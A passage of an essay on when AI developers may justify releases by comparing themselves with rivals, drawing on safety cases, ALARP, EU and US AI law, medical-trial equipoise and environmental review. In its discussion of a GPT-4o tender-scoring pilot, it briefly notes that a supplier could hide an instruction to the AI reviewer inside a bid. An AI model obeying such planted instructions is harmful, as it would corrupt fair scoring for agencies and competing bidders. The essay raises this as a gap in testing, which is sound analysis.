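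Anthropic's training delay came three months after OpenAI's pause, but both companies were reacting to the same accident and the same acceleration in research. To separate imitation from a shared cause, researchers would need many similar cases, including some in which nobody held back, but they have only a handful, all different. The public record is also selective, because companies announce the restraint they want people to notice and can shelve other models without saying so. Every AI company in these cases held back only for a limited time or in a limited way, so the cases don't show what rivals would do if a leading developer stopped for years.

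These cases test developers' forecasts of their lead over rivals. Anthropic expected at least six months to pass before another company matched Mythos Preview, but it took less than one. Anthropic would have made a better estimate if it could have seen OpenAI's unreleased work. A developer that overestimates its lead will also overestimate how much time it can gain by holding back.

The Allies settled the question about the German bomb by capturing German papers while they could still have acted on the answer. AI companies can't seize one another's papers, but the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants the law to place in every frontier company would see internal plans as they changed. If the same evaluators worked at several companies, they could check whether one had changed its schedule after another slowed down.

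## Rules for comparative claims in safety engineering and AI regulation

Evaluators who could see several companies' plans would still need a rule for deciding when "safer than the alternative" is good enough. Safety engineers have used such rules for decades on railways, oil platforms and nuclear sites. These rules limit what an operator may compare itself with.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

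In Britain, an operator must write a safety case before running a nuclear plant or an offshore platform, showing that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this chatbot cannot give a novice usable instructions for making a nerve agent". The evidence might be a test in which 40 specialists spent two weeks trying to extract the instructions and failed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case that a novice will not succeed where specialists failed.

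A reviewer can accept the evidence and still reject the argument. If the specialists tested an older version of the chatbot, their failure shows little about the one on sale. Engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater, and a good safety case lists the likely ones in advance.

Lee and colleagues distinguish an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe, from a marginal claim, that it is at least as safe as some comparator. The marginal claim leads to the absolute one only with an extra premise:

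- The old system's risk is within the acceptable limit.
- The new system's risk is no higher than the old system's.
- Therefore the new system's risk is within the acceptable limit.

Showing that a new system is at least as safe as an old one doesn't show that it is acceptably safe unless the old one was. If the limit is one brake failure in a million stops, a brake that fails once in 10,000 stops is unacceptable, even if it replaces one that failed once in 9,000. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that researchers often omit this premise when they make comparative claims. Many don't say whether anyone had judged the comparator safe, or how much worse the new system would have to be to fail the comparison.

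### At least as good as the old railway

European transport regulators have a principle for such comparisons called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means overall, so a designer can accept more risk in one place in return for less in another. Suppose an old metro line has three serious injuries a year on its platforms and two on its trains. A new line with one on its platforms and three on its trains would pass, because the total falls from five to four, even though its trains are more dangerous.

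GAMAB resembles a competitor baseline, but it tends to raise standards rather than lower them, because once a safer line opens, it becomes part of the state of the art that the next line has to match. The railway also usually plans to retire the old trains, whereas an AI developer can only hope that customers will leave its rival.

The principle depends on having a reasonably safe system to compare with. If the old railway is dangerous, GAMAB allows a new one that is just as dangerous, and if nothing like the new system exists, GAMAB provides no standard. Williams and colleagues found that biosecurity experts occasionally reason more like the AI companies. If several laboratories already work with a virus, these experts may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which frontier AI developers don't have.

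### What more could the operator do?

British law starts from what an operator could still do to reduce the risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers usually speak of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the courts have let an operator reject a safety measure only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In numbers, the operator must adopt the measure unless

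cost > *F* × benefit

where *F* is greater than 1. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no fixed formula for *F*. Its rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major industrial accidents, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A £5 million blast wall expected to prevent one death over its lifetime would therefore cost about three times its benefit. An operator could probably refuse to build it if the plant posed little risk to the public, but not if the risk were high. Operators must therefore spend more on the same improvement when the situation is more dangerous. Under the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies, by contrast, a rival that makes the world more dangerous gives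 the company a reason to do less.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance that Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) issued in October 2025, holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources, so an operator also can't justify a lower standard by saying it lacks money.

The baseline for these decisions is established good practice, and HSE says that nobody may use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. Regulators decide what counts as good practice, drawing on approved codes, official guidance, technical standards and well-established industry methods. A practice does not qualify just because other companies follow it. ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires.

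The system has weaknesses. ONR concedes that good practice can only be a starting point for novel technology, and most of frontier AI is novel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a UK review of nuclear regulation blamed rigid use of good practice for wasted effort, "the stifling of innovation" and demands that grow over time without any clear link to risk. AI companies similarly complain that some expensive safeguards protect nobody. But the review wanted regulators to clarify their guidance, which is a much smaller change than letting each plant match the least careful one.

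### Arguments for removing protection

An operator might use the cost comparison to justify removing a safeguard it already has. Suppose a warehouse's sprinklers cost £400,000 a year to run and prevent an estimated £50,000 of harm. The owner argues that nobody would make it install them today, so it should be free to switch them off. Engineers call this "reverse ALARP". The offshore industry's own guidance, OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), has a section on avoiding it. Australia's rail regulator covers the same problem in ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021).

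HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another circular the regulator has since withdrawn, told inspectors that relaxing a control should be exceptional. Good reasons included new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. The circular ruled out choosing "a less protected but significantly cheaper option", and it required operators to assess every option against the same baseline case. The warehouse owner therefore can't start from an imaginary building without sprinklers, because the baseline includes the protection that good practice requires. HSE's current guidance keeps the rule about good practice, and ONR says it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides.

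This rule treats removing a safeguard more strictly than failing to add one, even though the sprinklers save the same number of lives either way. One reason is that an owner that has run sprinklers for years can hardly claim that running them is impracticable. The rule also guards against estimates that conveniently favour removal. HSE warned that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If fires in the warehouse were ten times as likely as the owner thought, the sprinklers would prevent £500,000 of harm a year and easily pay for themselves.

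A company that removes a biology filter because a rival has none makes a similar argument, but cites the rival's conduct instead of the cost saving. By HSE's reasoning, it would need evidence that the filter prevents less harm than it used to. The rival's model could in principle provide that evidence, but the company would have to show that its own users would switch to it.

ONR's guidance also limits whose risks an operator may count. An operator whose nuclear site endangers a neighbouring site can't include the neighbour's costs in its own calculation. It must consider outside hazards only if it can act to reduce them. An AI developer with strong evidence of displacement might try to count a rival's model as such a hazard. Otherwise, ONR reserves these trade-offs for itself, and can weigh the effect on risk at other operators' sites when it makes a regulatory decision. It does not think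 it has the authority to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on", which would be a matter for the government. Those needs would presumably include winning a technology race.

ONR does expect operators to compare acting with doing nothing in one situation, when they are deciding whether to empty an old radioactive waste store. Emptying the store can raise the risk for a few years, but leaving the waste where it is may be worse in the long run. The operator also has to consider other ways of dealing with the hazard and keep the temporary increase in risk as small and short as it can. This is the closest that nuclear safety comes to the argument that release is safer than abstaining, although here the hazard already exists and belongs to the operator.

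### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose a standard pattern for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The developer claims that its system is at least as safe as a named comparator, and supports this by measuring how consistent the system is, how capable it is, and how well it holds up when people or other AI systems try to expose its faults. The developer then shows that any increase in risk, Δ, is no larger than an agreed margin, δ, and justifies the choice of comparator.

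The pattern has been applied to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally two people score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It worked from the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules. It was not trained on past decisions, and such training could have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the pair of human reviewers was inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the pair of one AI and one human reviewer 2.8%.

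Lee and colleagues write the difference as −0.2%, but it is 0.2 percentage points, a relative fall in inconsistency of about 7%. On 200 tenders, 0.2 points is less than half a tender. If each tender counted simply as consistent or inconsistent and the samples were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. The real measure must be finer, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 tenders, and using the same tenders for both pairs would also improve the precision. The paper describes significance tests but gives no interval for the difference.

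The margin causes a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues set δ at 5% and define Δ as the difference between the two processes, but then compare the 5% with the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. That test would have passed an AI process that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time, far more often than the people it was supposed to match. Applying the margin to the difference, as Δ is defined, would have allowed a rate of almost 8%. A margin of half a percentage point would fit the claim of "no worse" much better. But if both processes were inconsistent 3% of the time, reliably showing that the AI process met that margin with yes-or-no results would take roughly 14,000 tenders for each process.

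The trial provides some evidence that replacing one reviewer with GPT-4o doesn't make scoring much more erratic. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because two reviewers who both favour well-known suppliers will agree almost every time. The top claim also covers safety and fairness, but the paper only gives rates for inconsistency. The case also leaves out the adversarial tests that the pattern recommends. A supplier could hide an instruction to the AI in its bid, which wouldn't work on a human reviewer, and a comparison of ordinary scoring wouldn't detect it.

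Lee and colleagues do not argue that the human process is a safe comparator, because procurement policy already accepts it. But acceptance does not show that a process is safe, and no one had certified this one. The trial therefore supports only the conclusion that if the human process was consistent enough, the new one probably is too. Lee and colleagues go further and conclude that agencies can safely adopt the system. They also rely on a comparator that nobody has shown to be safe, a habit they criticise in other studies.

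### A safety case for releasing a model

A developer could argue in the same form that release is safer than abstaining. The argument would need a precise top claim, for example that releasing a model to the public this March will lead to a lower risk of a mass-casualty biological attack over the next year than withholding it for that year. If the claim were about "risk" in general, readers could miss that release might reduce accidents but increase misuse. The four premises then become four smaller claims.

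| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will deploy within the year | A rival model already on sale, or an outside evaluator's view of the rival's plans | The rival has postponed its launch, or would wait if the developer did |
| The rival's system is comparable and less safe | The same tests on both systems, with safeguards on and off | The rival's safeguards stop as many attacks by other means |
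| The release displaces the rival's | Forecasts of switching, checked against earlier launches, with separate figures for malicious users | People use both systems, or malicious users stay with the rival |
| The developer has no safer option | Risk estimates for delay, restricted access and extra safeguards | One of these options has a lower expected risk |

The developer can gather most of the evidence for the last claim without knowing a rival's secrets. ONR expects operators in novel or high-risk situations to start with the safest option and explain why they can't reasonably adopt it before moving to the next safest. They also have to consider partial measures and combinations of measures. A developer following this method would first explain why it couldn't withhold the model, then why it couldn't limit access to vetted laboratories, and so on, considering an unrestricted launch last.

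Lee and colleagues also want every safety case to state what would trigger a new review. If a developer justifies a release by a rival's planned launch, the rival cancelling that launch should be one trigger, since it would remove the reason for the release. The developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw it after such a review, so it would need much stronger evidence before release.

Even if all four claims held, the case would still be marginal. In the invented example at the start, the yearly risk was 3.5% with immediate release and 4% with abstention. HSE's 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. If the severe harm in the example were of that kind, the risk after release would be 175 times the limit. The developer could not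 call the release acceptably safe, even though it might have been the better of the two options.

### Which comparisons AI law allows

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to those that pose "systemic risk", which is defined by comparison with other models. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the accompanying code of practice explain that the term means risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. Because this baseline moves as models improve, a model could in principle stop meeting the definition once others have overtaken it. The Act also presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that stays fixed until someone changes it.

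The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets an absolute test for going ahead, which does not change when a rival is less careful. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, applies this test by letting a developer build, release or use a model only when the developer has judged the risk acceptable.

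A developer can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. By METR's account, the developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators or repeat the full assessment every six months. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the developer need not publish summaries of its reports.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* normally requires the reference model to have been assessed under the Code and found acceptable. This requirement supplies the premise missing from the tender case. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and what protects it, which is easy with its own earlier models but difficult with a rival's closed one.

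The Code is more permissive about security. It exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief has little to gain from stealing a worse version of something free. METR's sample policy keeps the protections for any model that is "not inferior" to such an open one, so an equally capable model isn't exempt. The comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately, because a model that is weaker overall but better at virology would still be worth stealing. Each stronger open release raises the baseline and lets more closed models go unprotected. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to allow comparison with rivals' open models for security, but its position on other safeguards is less clear.

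California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, in effect uses a pre-AI baseline for information and rules out the competitor baseline. The law mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Its definition of that risk excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard a recipe that is in a library book, but not one that is available only from a rival's chatbot.

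The exclusion covers information but not actions, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself. It may not cover a model that corrects a novice's mistakes either, since a book can't do that. Its test could also weaken over time, because once someone posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, the public can get it from a source that is not a foundation model. Where a model causes harm in combination with other software, SB 53 counts the harm if the model materially contributed to it, so the developer can't escape by showing that another tool would have been enough. This resembles the House of Lords' approach to careless employers in the asbestos cases.

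New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would have been responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the person's act was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design or better safeguards. This test compares the release with what a reasonable developer would have done, not with what a rival did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that adopted much of California's approach, so it should now treat information from other tools much as California's law does.

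A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's may also have trouble defending an ordinary negligence case. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that once recognised a danger and guarded against it can hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

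## Choosing the comparison treatment in medical trials

In a medical trial, some patients actually receive the baseline, which is whatever treatment the researchers chose for comparison. Doctors and philosophers have therefore argued for decades about which comparisons are fair. In their most bitter dispute, researchers defended giving some patients no treatment by arguing that those patients would have received none anyway.

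### Clinical equipoise

A doctor who knows that treatment B is better than treatment A shouldn't let a coin toss assign a patient to A. Researchers call the uncertainty that makes random assignment acceptable "equipoise", and they used to assume that the investigator personally had to be uncertain. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this standard would rule out almost every trial, because investigators usually start a trial when they suspect that the new treatment is better. Even if they began neutral, the first pair of results would lead them to favor one treatment.

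Freedman proposed the standard of clinical equipoise, which is honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. A trial can meet this standard even if the investigator strongly prefers treatment B, and would want it for a family member, as long as responsible and competent colleagues prefer treatment A. Freedman reasoned that medicine advances by persuading the profession. Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has established, not by guessing well, so one doctor's hunch doesn't determine what patients should get.

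The standard requires that experts disagree when the trial starts, and that the design make it reasonable to expect a successful trial to settle the disagreement. The first condition rules out testing quack cures that no expert supports, however much political pressure there is to try them. The second rules out trials so artificial that no doctor would change practice because of them. A trial must stop once no open-minded clinician who had seen the results would still favour the weaker treatment, even if that is long before the planned end. Investigators with a firm preference may have to tell patients about it.

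Freedman doesn't say how much disagreement among specialists is enough, so it is unclear whether his standard is met when 95 out of 100 prefer the same drug. One could also require each physician to be uncertain, but *In the Literature* (2004), an article in an American Medical Association ethics journal, objects that this brings back the unreliable personal judgments Freedman wanted to avoid.

Clinical equipoise also rules out a placebo when a proven treatment exists, because experts already agree that the treatment is better. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, has a similar rule. Under the current version, from October 2024, researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also use something less than the best proven treatment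 if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result. The second exception could cover a trial of a headache pill but not a trial of a drug for bacterial meningitis.

### The zidovudine trials

In February 1994 an American and French trial known as Protocol 076 found that zidovudine, an early HIV drug also called AZT, cut the share of babies infected by their mothers from about 25% to 8%. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, women started taking the drug between 14 and 34 weeks of pregnancy and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. American officials recommended the treatment that August. The New York Review of Books put the cost at about $800, far more than most poor countries could pay.

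Researchers therefore set up trials of shorter, cheaper courses in sub-Saharan Africa and Thailand, nearly all of which gave some of the women a placebo. Studdert and Brennan (1998), in *Clinical trials in developing countries*, count at least nine with US government funding, five funded by other governments and one funded by the United Nations. The American campaign group Public Citizen complained of a "dangerous double standard" in its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos*. Both US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman zidovudine or another effective drug, but only one of the 16 studies in the developing world gave zidovudine to every group.

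The funders replied that women at the trial sites normally received no preventive treatment, so a placebo matched the local standard of care. Varmus and Satcher (1997), who ran the agencies that paid for many of the trials, added in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* that nobody had shown the long course to work in those countries, which couldn't afford it.

They also had a scientific argument. Suppose 15% of babies are infected under a short course of treatment and 10% under the long one. A health ministry that can't afford the long course still doesn't know whether the short one is worth buying, because the rate without treatment might be 16% or 30%. Old records would not have settled this reliably because, as Jane Pitt, a paediatrician at Columbia University, pointed out, transmission rates had varied considerably over time.

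*The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997) compares these arguments with the defence of the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers followed 412 poor Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972. The researchers continued long after penicillin was known to work, and some argued that the men would probably not have been treated anyway. That prediction was partly wrong, because many of the men did get treatment from other doctors, to the researchers' regret. An investigator who needs an untreated group has little reason to check whether its members would have gone untreated anyway.

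Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over Angell's comparison with Tuskegee. The comparison was unfair in some ways, because the Tuskegee researchers deceived the men, while the women in the zidovudine trials had at least formally consented. Angell's narrower point is harder to answer. Under the Declaration of Helsinki at the time, every patient was supposed to get the "best proven" treatment, but the funders had substituted the local standard of care. If that were acceptable, companies could take any trial forbidden at home to a country with worse care.

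Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of Public Citizen, argued that the placebo groups were also unnecessary. Their *Letter on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials* (1999) cites 1993 data showing that most transmission happens in the last weeks of pregnancy and during delivery. In Protocol 076 itself, women who took the drug for longer were no less likely to infect their babies. Short courses were therefore very likely to beat a placebo, and researchers could have compared them with the long course instead.

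Marc Lallemant's team did this in Thailand, although, according to Angell, the US National Institutes of Health had pressed him to include a placebo group. Two trials in the same country therefore give a rough measure of the harm under each design.

| | Placebo trial | Trial against a long course |
|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 397 | 1,437 |
| Main results known | February 1998 | 2000 |
| Babies infected, comparison group | 18.9% | 6.5% |
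| Babies infected, short course | 9.4% | 10.5% with the shortest course |

The placebo trial found that a short course costing about $50 halved transmission. The trial needed far fewer women than Lallemant's and finished earlier, although it had also started earlier. But 37 babies in its placebo group were infected, when about 13 would have been at the rate Lallemant's team found with the long course. His team stopped using the shortest course after an interim analysis showed it was too short, and found that two intermediate courses did about as well as the long one.

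The CDC and the Thai government announced the result of the placebo trial in February 1998, and placebo use ended in Thailand and Côte d'Ivoire. Both sides claimed vindication. The funders had their quick, clear answer, and the critics could say that earlier evidence had predicted it. In Côte d'Ivoire, where most mothers breastfed, the short course reduced transmission by only 37% at three months. This gives some support to Varmus and Satcher's concern that results from rich countries might not apply elsewhere.

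The dispute continued after the placebo groups ended. Lurie's group complained in Public Citizen's *Health Group Attacks Second Generation* (1998) that the designs of several new studies still didn't include the short course. But the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the HIVNET 012 Perinatal HIV Prevention Study* (2005) found that a Ugandan trial had been ethical both before and after it dropped its placebo groups.

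### Can an unjust status quo be the baseline?

The funders were right that most of these women would otherwise have received no treatment. A ministry deciding whether to spend $50 per pregnancy needed to know what would happen if it spent nothing, so the untreated rate was the right baseline for that decision, even though the lack of treatment was unjust.

It is a much weaker guide to what the researchers owed the women in their trials. The researchers couldn't pay for treatment across Africa, but they could decide what their own participants received. This put them in the position of the weapons laboratory in Williams's story rather than that of George, who had no say over whether its research went ahead. The price of zidovudine could also change, and the manufacturer cut it for poor countries in March 1998. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* (2016) criticizes the whole debate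 for focusing on trial methods and ignoring that treatments existed but were unaffordable.

The best defence of the placebo trials is that no woman was worse off for joining, and those who received the drug were much better off. If a ban on placebos had meant no trials at all, babies would have been infected to uphold a principle. So it matters whether another design would have worked. The Harvard committee that Studdert and Brennan draw on rejected a placebo in Lallemant's proposal because a comparison with the long course was feasible and because the committee doubted that a placebo met even the Thai standard of care. It therefore never had to decide whether poorer countries could have lower standards.

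Official guidance remains divided on what standard of care a trial's comparison group must receive. The Declaration of Helsinki became stricter in 2000, but *Microbicides Development Programme* lists later guidelines from Britain, the United States and the United Nations that contradict its requirement of the highest standard everywhere. A reasonable position is that researchers may use an unjust status quo to measure how much a treatment helps, but may leave participants in it only if they cannot change it for them or if no fairer trial would answer the question.

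### Treatments that are "not much worse"

When a good treatment already exists, a new one can be useful without being more effective, for example because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Researchers then often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) explains that the estimated difference has to stay within the margin even at the end of its confidence interval least favorable to the new treatment.

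Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and 60% would recover without it. A new drug passes if the trial rules out a cure rate more than 10 percentage points below the antibiotic's. The new drug cures 78%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 2 points better, so it passes. In a smaller trial with the same cure rates, the interval might run from 12 points worse to 8 points better, and the drug would fail.

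*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) reports that regulators recommend calculating the margin in two ways and using the narrower result. One method preserves a share of the old treatment's advantage over a placebo, typically at least half. In the example, preserving half of the 20-point advantage gives a margin of 10 points. The other method sets the margin by how much effectiveness doctors would give up for the new drug's other benefits. *Reserve antibiotics* reports that regulators currently allow margins of 10 to 20 points for the main trials of antibiotics, depending on the infection.

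Because non-inferiority trials usually have no untreated group, a new drug can look as good as the old one simply because most patients in both groups forgot to take their pills. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* estimates that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An uplift trial that compares a new AI model with a rival's model has the same weakness, because the two will look equally harmless if participants barely use either.

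Standards can also slip over a series of these trials, which researchers call biocreep. Suppose each new antibiotic cures 4 percentage points fewer patients than the one before, with cure rates of 80%, 76%, 72%, 68% and 64%. In large enough trials, every drug could pass a comparison with its predecessor, even though the fifth is barely better than no treatment. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends tying margins partly to the original placebo-controlled results. In this example, if the margin were 10 points below the first drug, the fourth drug would fail. Biocreep is the medical version of the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and the remedy resembles a fixed-date baseline.

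Biocreep seems much rarer in practice than expected from the arithmetic. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues reviewed 175 antibiotic trials and found few signs of it (*Novel Antibiotics May Be Noninferior but Are They Becoming Less Effective?*). Soonawala (2010) found that treatments accepted as non-inferior were on average about as effective as the standard ones, although researchers may have left some bad results unpublished.

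Gladstone and Vach are more worried. They looked at the margins in 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the standard. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, a treatment that passed a typical trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. But they concede that the evidence points to an average difference near zero. When they assumed that only half of the entering treatments were worse, the average chance fell to 36%. The margins alone therefore give weak protection, and standards have held up largely because most new treatments were decent.

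*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes a type of dissolving heart stent that passed several early non-inferiority trials but turned out to cause more late blood clots than metal stents, when it was supposed to cause fewer. The manufacturer stopped selling the leading version in 2017. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins that researchers had set as a fixed number of percentage points, and almost one in four of the results changed. A 2-point margin that looks strict when researchers expect 10% of patients to have a heart attack is very loose if only 3% do.

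AI developers can't assume that creep will be as rare for them as it is in drug trials. Drug researchers count cures and deaths, and a regulator usually has to approve the margin. A company that compares its safeguards with a rival's chooses its own margin and has no outcomes to count for the worst harms.

### Therapy chatbots

Recent trials of therapy chatbots show how much a result can depend on what the comparison group receives. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on generative AI, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The comparison group was on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, so the chatbot accounts for only about 3.5 points of its users' improvement.

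Comparing a treatment with a waiting list may overstate its benefit. In a 2014 analysis of depression trials, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who received no treatment and weren't waiting for any. Those on waiting lists may put off helping themselves because they expect treatment soon. The Dartmouth researchers said the improvement in their trial was comparable to what studies report for ordinary outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial received therapy from a person.

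Two other trials used more demanding comparisons.

| Chatbot | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Clearly better than waiting |
| Fido | Self-help book | Both groups improved, with no clear difference |
| Friend | Regular sessions with a human therapist | Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and 45–50% with the therapist |

The comparison groups can't explain the whole pattern, because the chatbots and patients also differed. Fido followed scripts and its users were mildly depressed young adults, while the Friend trial involved women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. But a company could truthfully advertise a chatbot as effective because it did better than a waiting list, and never learn whether a $15 book would have worked as well.

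The waiting list is still the right baseline for someone who would otherwise wait six months for an appointment, but not for a health service that is thinking of replacing its therapists. Even for people on a waiting list, it is becoming outdated, since they can now talk to a general-purpose chatbot for free. The Dartmouth team monitored Therabot's messages and could step in if one was unsafe, so its result doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be without supervision.

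### Research, care and release

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in two papers in 2002 and 2003 that requiring equipoise confuses research with medical care. A doctor tries to help the current patient, while an investigator tries to learn something that will help future patients, and so assigns treatments at random, gives placebos and takes blood samples that don't benefit the participant. Miller and Brody concluded that investigators don't owe participants the best available treatment, but must avoid exploiting them by offering a worthwhile study, reasonable risks and an honest explanation. On this view, a short placebo-controlled trial of a new antidepressant can be ethical even though effective antidepressants exist.

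Charles Weijer and Paul Miller replied that patients often join trials through their own doctors, who still have duties to them once the research begins. Weijer and Miller would apply equipoise to anything researchers offer as treatment, and judge purely scientific procedures, such as an extra blood test, by whether the risk is small and justified by the knowledge gained. The philosopher Alex London defends equipoise without relying on the doctor's role. He argues that a study shows equal concern for its participants only if each receives something that at least some reasonable experts would recommend.

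London's version of equipoise is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't depend on a doctor's duty of care, which AI developers don't have toward their users. Miller and Brody's objection would be a strong argument against applying a version that does depend on that duty. But their alternative also requires reasonable risks and consent, so it wouldn't make releasing a dangerous model much easier to defend.

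Freedman's reliance on the expert community carries over to AI releases. A developer that believes its release is safer than a rival's is like an investigator with a treatment preference. It may be right, but it should have to persuade competent people who don't work for it. But disagreement among those people can't be enough to permit a release. In a trial, disagreement means respectable experts would recommend either treatment. AI experts disagree about nearly every catastrophic risk, so a company that took disagreement as permission could release almost anything. A general release also tends to fail Freedman's second condition, because it leaves no comparison group and may not settle the dispute. Releasing a model to some customers months before others would come closer to meeting that condition.

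The Helsinki rule would also be a useful default for AI. It would require a developer to compare its safeguards with the best proven ones and to justify anything less. A rival's carelessness would not count as a scientific reason for an exception, and no exception would be allowed where the added risk was of serious or irreversible harm.

Trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A developer could similarly name in advance the findings that would make it withdraw a model, and let outsiders see the data. This would work for bad medical advice from a closed model, where harms are frequent enough to count, but not for an engineered pandemic or an open-weight model.

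Consent doesn't carry over from medical trials to chatbot deployment. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part and can leave, and most of the risk falls on them. People who use a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, but someone who catches a virus that a stranger designed with its help hasn't agreed to anything. Medical researchers face a small version of this problem when they deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, since a volunteer could infect a flatmate. The volunteer's consent doesn't cover the flatmate, so researchers keep the volunteer in quarantine until the danger has passed.

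## Alternatives and substitution in environmental review

Governments often approve projects whose risks fall on people who never agreed to them, such as the neighbours of a new mine. Many countries first require an environmental review that compares the project with what would happen without it. Mining companies have long argued in these reviews that if they didn't mine their coal, someone else would mine the same amount. Judges have been examining that argument for two decades, and economists have estimated how much of the coal other producers would replace.

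### The no-action alternative

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it approves a project with significant environmental effects. The statement has to compare the project with a reasonable range of alternatives, including the no-action alternative, which is the predicted outcome if the agency doesn't approve the project.

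In guidance from 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, told agencies to include the predictable actions of others in that prediction. If refusing permission for a railway would lead to a new road and more lorries, the agency should include the lorries. A rival's response can therefore be a legitimate part of the baseline if it is predictable.

Studying other alternatives keeps an agency from considering only the project and its absence, but a narrow statement of purpose can exclude those alternatives. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never studied giving each its own supply. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected the review, warning that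 an agency could "contrive a purpose so slender" that it excluded the competing options. But in 1991 another appeals court upheld a review of a cargo hub at Toledo's airport that seriously considered only expanding the airport or doing nothing.

An AI developer could narrow its alternatives in the same way by stating that its purpose is to launch a model to the public in March, which leaves launching and not launching as the only options. If its stated purpose were to give security teams better tools, it would also have to consider limited access.

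### American law since 2025

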